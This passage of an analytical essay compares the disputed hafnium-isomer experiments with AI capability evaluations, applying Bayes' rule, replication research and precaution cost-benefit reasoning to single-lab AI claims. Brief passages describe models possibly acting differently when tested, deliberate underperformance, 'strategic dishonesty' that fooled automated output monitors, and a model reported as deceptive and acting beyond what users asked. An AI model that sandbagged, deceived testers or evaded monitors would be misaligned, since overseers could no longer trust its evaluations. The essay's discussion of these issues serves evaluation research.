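| Who controls access | Several separate laboratories | The developer, except for open-weight models |
| Cost of a decisive test | Time at a synchrotron and a tiny sample | Often modest for a success, while no budget makes a failure final |
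| Prior theory | Predicted an effect about ten million times smaller | Cannot predict which tasks a model will manage |
| Stability | Every nucleus of the isomer is the same | Developers replace versions within months or weeks |
| Secrecy | Both sides published, apart from the later TRIP experiment | Developers publish scores but withhold much of the evidence |
| Speed of change | The null result of 2001 still holds | A failure in April 2026 was out of date in May |

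The need for consent has hindered AI evaluators more than the isomer's scarcity hindered physicists. The target in the second Argonne test held only about five billionths of a gram of the isomer, but the national laboratories did not need anyone's permission to use it. A copy of an AI model costs almost nothing to make, but an outsider can test a closed model properly only if its owner consents.

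The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, retrain it and look inside it. Researchers have used open models to show that retraining and inspection uncover harmful behaviour that questions alone miss. An open model is also as stable as a nucleus, because the file does not change and two laboratories can confirm that they have identical copies. If a developer claimed that its open model had a dangerous capability, dozens of groups could check within days. But attackers could also remove the model's safeguards and use it, and the developer could not take it back. Publishing the weights is therefore a bad way to check the claim if the model really is dangerous. It would be better to give several independent groups controlled access to one preserved version.

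The cost of testing is harder to compare. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, ten full-length attempts at one of AISI's networks would cost $10,000. Building a realistic network and paying people who can interpret the results probably costs far more. A trial of whether novices can do laboratory work with AI takes longer. But a claim about hacking can be tested without a facility like a synchrotron, and one sound test can settle it if the model succeeds.

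Physicists had a strong theoretical reason to doubt Collins before anyone repeated his experiment. Evaluators have no comparable theory for predicting whether a new AI model can break into a network, and their best substitute is the recent trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February had shortened this to 4.7 months. The first rate implies growth of about 2.8 times in a year, and the second about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend.

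An evaluator should therefore start with different expectations than the physicists did. When a developer reports that its new model can do something the previous one could almost do, the claim fits the trend and is fairly plausible before anyone checks it. A report that a model had far exceeded the trend would deserve more suspicion, but recent trends have been a poor guide to how large a jump is possible.

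Secrecy starts earlier in AI than it did in the hafnium case. Physicists could read the Texas group's papers and argue about its filters, gamma-ray lines and error bars, whereas in AI the original reports already leave out details. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an index of developers' transparency in which the average score for 2025 was 40 out of 100 and no major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Without that information, outsiders can't rule out that the model had memorised the answers.

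### Why a failed test means less in AI

Collins's claim implied that X-rays of a certain energy and strength would speed up the decay of any sample of the isomer by a calculable amount. This had to hold in every laboratory, so one sensitive experiment that found no effect was enough to refute it. The positive result, a rise of a few per cent, was much easier to doubt.

A claim that a model has a dangerous capability usually means only that some method can get the model to do a particular thing. One successful method proves the claim, but a failed attempt rules out only the method tried. Countless others remain, and Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who can only ask the model questions has no efficient way to cover them all. For example, AISI's unsuccessful test on Cooling Tower left open whether a larger budget would have been enough.

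An AI model can also behave differently because it is being tested, which a hafnium nucleus cannot do. Apollo Research raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might partly reflect its awareness that it was under evaluation. Access to a model's internal workings may help evaluators detect deliberate underperformance, which is one of the better arguments for giving them that access.

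An outsider's failure to reproduce an AI result is weak evidence partly because developers make vague claims. Suppose a developer reports that a particular version succeeds in 70% of attempts, and hands over that version with its instructions and tools. If an outsider then fails ten times in a row, something is wrong with the report, because at a 70% success rate that would happen only about six times in a million. A claim this specific is nearly as easy to refute as Collins's was. If the reported rate is 10%, however, ten failures in a row would happen about 35% of the time, and the outsider would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

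Outsiders are therefore likely to catch different mistakes in AI than in the hafnium case. The Argonne team exposed a false alarm. In AI, an outsider can overturn a developer's reassurance by eliciting the dangerous capability once, but a developer that exaggerates a danger can blame every failed replication on poor elicitation, much as Collins blamed the aluminium in the Argonne target. A critic of an alarming claim should therefore ask the developer to demonstrate the capability on the preserved version of the model, using a task the critic chooses, rather than rely on failing to reproduce the result.

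### When an AI success is an artefact

One objection is that reported successes in AI can be as false as the Texas group's. A model may have seen the solution in training or exploited a scoring error, or staff may have helped it more than they realised. If so, a reported success is no better as evidence than a rise in a detector's counts, and should not be trusted more than a failure.

The objection is correct about reported successes, but much less so about verified ones. In AISI's company network test, the model had to take over the whole system through a long chain of steps. A lucky guess would not achieve that, and a lenient grader is an unlikely explanation for three complete runs. AISI also built the test and had no model to sell. The meaning of the success is still in doubt, because AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network, and nobody was defending it. AISI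 therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had got in.

The objection is much stronger when the result is a piece of text. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an experiment by Panfilov and colleagues on "strategic dishonesty", in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but gives an answer that would not work. These answers fooled all of the study's automated monitors that judged the model by its output. A tester who counted them as successes would report a danger that was not there. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite research that found that differences in how often attacks succeed often come from how researchers measured success, so comparisons between models can mislead too.

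An outsider with access can check for most artefacts fairly quickly. Reading the full record of the model's work can reveal a copied solution or a hint from staff. Changing the details of a task, or writing a new one after the model's training has ended, makes memorised answers much less useful. Running the finished program on a separate computer shows whether it works outside the test. The physicists had no equally quick way to find the cause of the rise in Collins's data, and they never identified it.

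These checks work best for hacking, because a tester can run the whole attack on an isolated network. In biology, testers have to rely on expert graders or harmless substitute tasks, so a reported success there needs more independent checking than one in hacking.

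## How far a single report should move belief and action

Officials and developers have to decide what to believe about a single-lab report, and what to do about it, before other groups have checked it. These are separate decisions. Someone may have good reason to take precautions even if they think a claim is probably false, or may reject a particular precaution as too burdensome even if they think the claim is probably true.

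### Bayes' rule in odds form

How much a report should change someone's mind depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand, and on how easily the same report could have appeared if the claim were false. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the two. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is:

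odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

In an invented example, a laboratory has an 80% chance of reporting an effect that is real and a 5% chance of reporting one that is absent, through bad luck, faulty equipment or wishful analysis. The likelihood ratio of a report is then 0.8 / 0.05, or 16. One reader hears such a report about an effect that contradicts well-tested physics, which they had given a 0.01% chance before the report. Another hears one about an AI model that can now do something its predecessor almost managed, which they had given a 30% chance.

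An independent group then runs its own test, also with a 5% chance of a false positive. If the group gets a null result, the likelihood ratio is the chance of that result when the claim is true divided by its chance when the claim is false. The ratio is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05, for a test with 95% sensitivity, and 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53, for a test with 50% sensitivity.

| | Claim against known physics | Claim that fits a trend |
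|---|---|---|
| Belief before the report | 0.01% | 30% |
| Belief after the report | 0.16% | 87% |
| After a null result, 95% sensitivity | 0.008% | 27% |
| After a null result, 50% sensitivity | 0.08% | 78% |
| After a positive result instead, 95% sensitivity | 3% | 99% |

The same report leaves one reader nearly convinced and the other still almost certain that the claim is false, and neither has made a mistake. A null result from a sensitive test roughly cancels the report, but one from an insensitive test leaves the second reader at 78%. Outside testers of AI often do not know which kind of test they have run.

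The 5% is the most doubtful number in the example. A developer can calculate how much of it comes from sampling error, but not how much comes from leaked answers or a lenient grader. If the true figure were 20%, the likelihood ratio would fall to 4, and the second reader's belief should rise only to 63%.

### Ioannidis's argument about published findings

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applied the same reasoning to whole fields of science. The prior odds are the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that researchers test. Multiplying this ratio by the sensitivity of a typical study and dividing by the study's false-positive rate gives the odds that a positive finding is true.

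Ioannidis gives the example of a search through 100,000 genetic variants for about ten that affect the risk of schizophrenia. Before the study, any one variant has about a 0.01% chance of being a real cause. With 60% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, a positive result multiplies that chance by 12, to 0.12%. Ioannidis then adds bias, which he defines as the share of analyses that should have come out negative but researchers report as positive, for instance because they tried several definitions and kept the best. A bias of 10% cuts that probability to 0.044%.

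The same bias would weaken the AI report in the invented example. A false claim would now have a 14.5% chance of producing a positive report, so the likelihood ratio would drop from 16 to 5.7, and the second reader's belief would reach 71% instead of 87%. More data can only partly fix this. With a bias of 10%, even a test with no sampling error has a likelihood ratio of at most 10, because one false claim in ten would still produce a positive report. A developer whose evaluation has this bias gains more by removing its source than by adding tasks.

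Ioannidis also argues that a lone positive finding deserves less trust when many teams are studying the same question. If ten teams test a false claim, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one gets a positive result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That result is weak evidence for a reader who doesn't hear about the negative ones. AI companies run many tests on many models, and the striking results get most of the attention.

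Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that more findings are false than people suspect, but found Ioannidis's proof partly circular. They argued that his model weakens the evidence from every study so much that hardly any could be convincing. Ioannidis (2007) replied in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* that his formulas work with any level of statistical significance, that the findings in his examples have between a 0.1% and an 85% chance of being true, and that their methods and his are "practically identical". The dispute is therefore mostly about how pessimistic the inputs should be. Goodman and Greenland are right that a reader should use the actual strength of a result where it is known. A model that completes a long attack no earlier model could finish is much stronger evidence than a score that barely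 passes a significance test.

Another limitation matters more for AI. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains that Ioannidis borrowed his model from medical diagnosis, where a patient either has the disease or does not. An AI model's ability comes in degrees, so before applying Bayes' rule to "the model can break into networks", someone has to turn it into a claim that is either true or false, such as "the model takes over this network in at least one attempt in ten".

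Repeated positive results from independent tests can make even an unlikely claim probable. In the schizophrenia example, each positive result multiplies the odds by 12, so two raise the chance from 0.01% to 1.4%, three to 15% and four to 67%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) make the general argument in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. They also note that of 166 reported links between genes and diseases that researchers had studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently.

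### What large replication projects have found

Several teams have since measured how often published findings hold up when tested again. The largest recent project is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). DARPA, which had earlier backed the hafnium programme, funded SCORE. The project's 865 researchers drew on 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences.

| Project | Findings tested | Share that replicated |
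|---|---|---|
| Psychology, early 2010s | 100 papers | 39% |
| Cancer biology | 50 experiments | Under half |
| Brazilian biomedicine | 47 experiments | 15% to 45%, depending on the criterion |
| SCORE, 2026 | 164 papers | 49%, or 29% to 75% depending on the criterion |

The figures for psychology and cancer biology come from The New York Times (2026), and those for Brazil from *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*. Tyner and colleagues (2026) report the SCORE replications in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. Their headline figure of 49% is the share of replications that found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. They also tried twelve other definitions of success, which produced the wide range. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications.

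Other SCORE teams tried easier checks. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), researchers who repeated the original analysis on the original data got at least roughly the same answer for 74% of 143 papers. The figure was 91% where the original researchers had shared both data and code. In a separate exercise, at least five analysts re-examined each of 100 papers using methods they chose themselves, and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion. The measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a paper that passes a re-analysis may still fail when someone collects new data.

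SCORE also gives some support for using prior judgement. Groups of people predicted which findings would replicate with 76% to 78% accuracy by their best measures, when about half of the findings did. Three automated methods were not consistently effective. However, the forecasters in the 2025 laboratory trial of AI overestimated how many novices would succeed.

### Why these rates do not carry over to AI

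The 49% replication rate in the SCORE sample is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a developer's claim will hold up, because Tyner and colleagues chose only positive findings from journals. Many of the most consequential statements in a system card are negative, such as that a model falls short of a threshold, and the SCORE rate doesn't measure how often those statements are wrong.

A typical social-science claim concerns an average across people, and a small sample can easily get that average wrong. One well-documented success, however, may be enough to show that a model can do something. Claims that one model is better than another are closer to the social-science case. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* warns that when testers run an open-ended task only a few times, the variation between runs can exceed the difference between models. It adds that a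 success under favourable conditions shows the upper limit of what a model can do, but not how reliably it does it.

A failed replication also means something different in AI testing. The SCORE replications had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Even so, Tyner and colleagues caution that some of their failures may be false negatives, or may reflect differences between the studies that nobody thought important. In the Brazilian project, an independent committee rejected about a third of the replications as invalid. AI testers usually don't know how sensitive their tests are, and they usually have no such committee.

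Finally, nobody has the data to calculate a replication rate for claims about AI. Vishwarupe and colleagues noted that outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims about Claude Mythos Preview. The tests that outsiders do run are a poor sample, because developers influence which models and claims outsiders can examine.

The drop in effect size on replication is a better guide than the replication rate. The Brazilian originals reported effects 60% larger than the replications did, and the SCORE originals reported effects more than twice as large. People who select striking results tend to select exaggerated ones in any field, including AI. A reader can therefore accept that a developer has found a real capability and still expect the published figure to be too high, especially if it is the best of several scores.

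### When two tests count as one

Multiplying likelihood ratios from different tests is valid only if the tests' errors are independent. Suppose two companies each report that their model has a dangerous capability, and both used the same public tasks and the same AI model as a grader. If the grader accepts plausible but wrong answers, it will do so for both companies.

In the invented example, two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 16, have a combined ratio of 256 and raise a belief of 30% to 99%. But if four out of five false alarms come from a fault in the tasks or grader that both tests share, the second test will repeat a false alarm from the first about 80% of the time. It would also succeed 80% of the time if the capability were real, so its likelihood ratio is about 1, and belief should stay at the 87% reached after the first report.

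Repeated attempts at the same problems within a single test are not independent either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that its margins of error may be too narrow for this reason.

New tasks help to distinguish one source of error from another. When OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, the company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public in the preceding months. All were in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra still did much better than its predecessor. The new test removed most of the doubt about memorised answers, but doubts about the company's methods remained because OpenAI had built and graded the test itself.

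### How far to trust a theoretical dismissal

The reader who gave the physics claim a 0.01% chance needs a reason for that number. Theorists might calculate that the effect has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being real. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the probability given that the argument behind it is sound. The theory could be wrong, the model of the situation could leave something out, or somebody could have made an arithmetical mistake. The full probability has two parts:

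P(claim) = P(claim if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(claim if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the theorists' argument is flawed, and that if it is, the claim has a 10% chance of being true. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.01%, to the probability that the claim is true. This is 100,000 times larger than the one in a billion the theorists calculated, so the total would hardly change if they had calculated one in a trillion instead.

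Ord and colleagues developed the point for disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely, using the safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to courts judging dangerous experiments. It mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. An error in the reasoning is far more likely than that, so a court should mainly ask how reliable the reasoning is.

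The theorists who dismissed hafnium triggering had a strong argument, but it did not justify odds of a billion to one against. Two of them had reached the same answer separately, which makes an arithmetical slip unlikely but does little to rule out a gap in the theory they shared. The work on tantalum had also survived a similar objection. A cautious reader might put the chance of a flaw in the argument at one in a hundred. The prior probability of triggering would then be 0.1%, and a report with a likelihood ratio of 16 would raise it to 1.6%.

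The measurements at Argonne strengthened the case against the effect Collins reported because they did not depend on the theory. Anyone who still believes in the effect has to suppose that the theory and the measurements were both wrong, for unrelated reasons.

The argument applies equally to reassuring estimates. A developer's estimate that a risk is very low depends on its tests being able to reveal the problem, and that assumption may be less certain than the estimate. But a flaw in the reasoning does not make the opposite conclusion likely, and a critic who finds one still has to estimate how probable the danger is without relying on that reasoning.

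### When precaution pays

A decision needs more than a probability. On average, a precaution is worth taking if:

probability × harm × share of the harm averted > cost of the precaution

Suppose the harm would be 1,000 units and the precaution would avert half of it at a cost of 10 units. The cut-off is then 10 / (1,000 × 0.5), or 2%. The cost has to include the damage the precaution does, such as the loss of a tool that defenders would have used.

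At a belief of 0.16%, the precaution would avert only 0.8 units on average, so it isn't worthwhile. At 87%, it would avert 436 and easily is. The second reader should have taken the precaution even before hearing the report, because 30% was already well above the 2% cut-off. With these figures, a report with a likelihood ratio of 16 changes the decision only for readers whose prior belief was between about 0.13% and 2%. Reassuring evidence likewise changes the decision only if it moves belief across the cut-off. One sensitive null result brings the second reader down to 27%, where the precaution is still worthwhile. Two independent null results would bring the belief just below 2%, but it would take ten if each had only 50% sensitivity.

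A test has value if it might change the decision. For the reader at 0.16%, a test that is never wrong has a 0.16% chance of revealing a real danger. The precaution would then avert 500 units at a cost of 10, so the test is worth up to 0.0016 × 490, or about 0.8 units. For readers above the cut-off, the test is valuable because it might show that the precaution is unnecessary.

| Belief | Average harm averted by the precaution | Best choice without a test | Most that a decisive test is worth |
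|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.8 | No precaution | 0.8 |
| 2% | 10 | Either | 9.8 |
| 27% | about 130 | Precaution | about 7 |
| 87% | 436 | Precaution | 1.3 |

If a unit is a million dollars, the sceptical reader should refuse to spend $10 million on the precaution but could reasonably spend several hundred thousand on a decisive test. By the same reasoning, it made sense to pay for a synchrotron experiment on hafnium but not to plan production of the isomer.

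The test has to be accurate, though. With 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, a positive result would raise the sceptic's belief from 0.16% to 3%, which is enough to justify the precaution. Most positive results would still be false alarms, which reduces the test's value to about 0.25 units. With 50% sensitivity and the same false-positive rate, a positive result would raise belief to only 1.6%. The sceptic would then skip the precaution whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing by itself.

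### Safeguards adopted before the evidence was in

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required the stronger protections unless the company had established that a model was far enough below the relevant threshold.

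The measures were fairly narrow. Anthropic added software to screen questions and answers for help with such weapons, offered rewards to people who found ways round it, and introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, because a model's files are so large that a slow connection gives staff time to notice a theft. Anthropic expected the screening to block some legitimate questions. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but set no date for deciding.

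*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the company for changing its earlier promises. One commenter quotes Anthropic's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional" and asks how a model that has reached the higher level differs from one that the company only treats as if it had. The two are the same for users on the day of release. The difference appears later, because a company that has confirmed a danger has no reason to remove the safeguards, while one that acted on a suspicion should keep investigating.

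In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar choice about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run programs. It treated the model as having reached its High threshold in biology and chemistry, meaning that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, though it had no "definitive evidence" of this. The evidence was mixed. The model did no better than earlier ones on a test of virology troubleshooting. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that SecureBio, an outside group, had picked because an earlier model usually failed them. The earlier model averaged 1.5. Experts who tried ChatGPT agent thought it could save trained researchers days of work, but also found mistakes that could set a less experienced person back by months.

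OpenAI argued mainly that small improvements add up. Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and each new step looked minor by itself. This is a sound reason to be cautious and to compare each model with a fixed baseline. Suppose five successive models each gain three percentage points on a test with a margin of error of ten points. Comparing each model only with the one before it would not show a clear change, but the fifth would score 15 points above the original baseline.

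An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards, even though nobody could say for sure that it enabled novices. *Risky Business*, an assessment by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, praised the decision as an example for other developers. But OpenAI went on to give GPT-5's reasoning model the same classification, and in August 2026 it was still treating new models as High in biology. These more capable models may well have deserved it, but carrying a classification over from one model to the next gives the developer little reason to find out whether the original suspicion was correct.

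The doubt about Astra's hacking ability lasted only 25 days. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not yet rule out the Critical level, it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It delayed parts of the release while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI took these precautions while it was still gathering evidence, and that evidence changed the classification from a suspicion to a finding.

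OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 was different because it concerned alignment rather than capability. The company had planned to release the model in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back. Safeguards against malicious users would not have solved these problems. The decision was costly but reversible, since a company can release a model later but cannot undo the harm a released one has done. Deception also makes a null result on other tests less informative, because the model may have misled its testers.

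### Enormous stakes and slow replication

A critic could object that the cost formula justifies any precaution if the imagined harm is large enough. If the harm in the example were a million units instead of 1,000, the cut-off would fall to 0.002%, and even the sceptic, whose probability is 0.16%, should take the precaution. DARPA's argument from technological surprise had roughly this form.

The conclusion is partly right. People insure their houses against very unlikely fires, and a cheap precaution against a well-founded 0.16% chance of catastrophe is also reasonable. But the formula includes the share of the harm that the precaution would avert, which advocates tend to leave out. An American hafnium bomb would have done little to protect anyone from a foreign one. Drastic precautions can also cause great harm, for instance by starting an arms race, and the small probabilities of such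 harm belong in the calculation too. No budget can cover precautions against every far-fetched danger of that size.

Large stakes are also a poor reason to skip the test. If the harm were a million units, a decisive test done before taking the precaution would be worth almost 10 units to the sceptic, nearly the full cost of the precaution, because the test would very probably show that the precaution was unnecessary.

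The opposite objection is that replication takes too long. Active Site's laboratory trial took more than a year to set up and run, and developers may replace a model within months. The objection is right for anyone whose belief is well above the cut-off. Suppose the 1,000 units of harm and the 10 units of cost would both be spread evenly over a year. At a belief of 87%, each month without the precaution causes about 36 units of avoidable harm on average and saves less than one unit of cost. At 0.16%, a month's wait causes less than 0.1 units of harm for the same saving. So the reader at 87% should take the precaution before the test is done, while the sceptic should wait for the result.

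This reasoning assumes that people can start or stop the precaution at any time. But a developer cannot undo some steps, such as publishing a model's weights. The developer should finish the test before taking such a step, even if the danger looks fairly unlikely, because a later discovery would come too late.

### A graded response

These calculations suggest a response that grows with the evidence.

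| Belief in the claim | Precaution | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Well below the cut-off | None, apart from steps that cost almost nothing | Pay for one if it is cheap and sensitive |
| Near the cut-off | Cheap safeguards that are easy to remove | Pay for one at once, since it is worth most here |
| Well above the cut-off | Full safeguards immediately | Pay for one to learn whether some safeguards can go |

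The response to a single-lab report should be provisional, whatever its level. The organisation responding should state that it is acting on a suspicion, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, so that people do not later cite the precaution as proof of the danger. It should also prefer measures it can reverse. It can remove screening software in a day, but a factory or a new weapons programme acquires staff and supporters who want to keep it.

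The organisation should set a review date when it adopts the measure. For an AI model, the review should happen within months, because once the developer has replaced the model, a review will mainly be of historical interest. Before the review, someone independent should have run a test, with money set aside for it from the start. Developers' current promises are much weaker. The OpenAI policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for example, offers outside evaluation only "when available and feasible".

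The evaluator and the organisation should agree beforehand which result would lead to which decision. They also need to estimate the test's sensitivity, for example by running it on a model already known to have the ability and seeing how often the test detects it. If the test misses the ability in that model, a null result on the new model is only weak evidence that the new model lacks it.

They also have to decide what happens if nobody has run the test by the review date. If the safeguards on an AI model lapsed, a developer that found them expensive could get rid of them by refusing access to evaluators. The safeguards should therefore stay in place until the developer has allowed a fair test. Public funding for a programme based on an unconfirmed effect should instead stop. Both defaults give the party that controls the evidence a reason to let others examine it.
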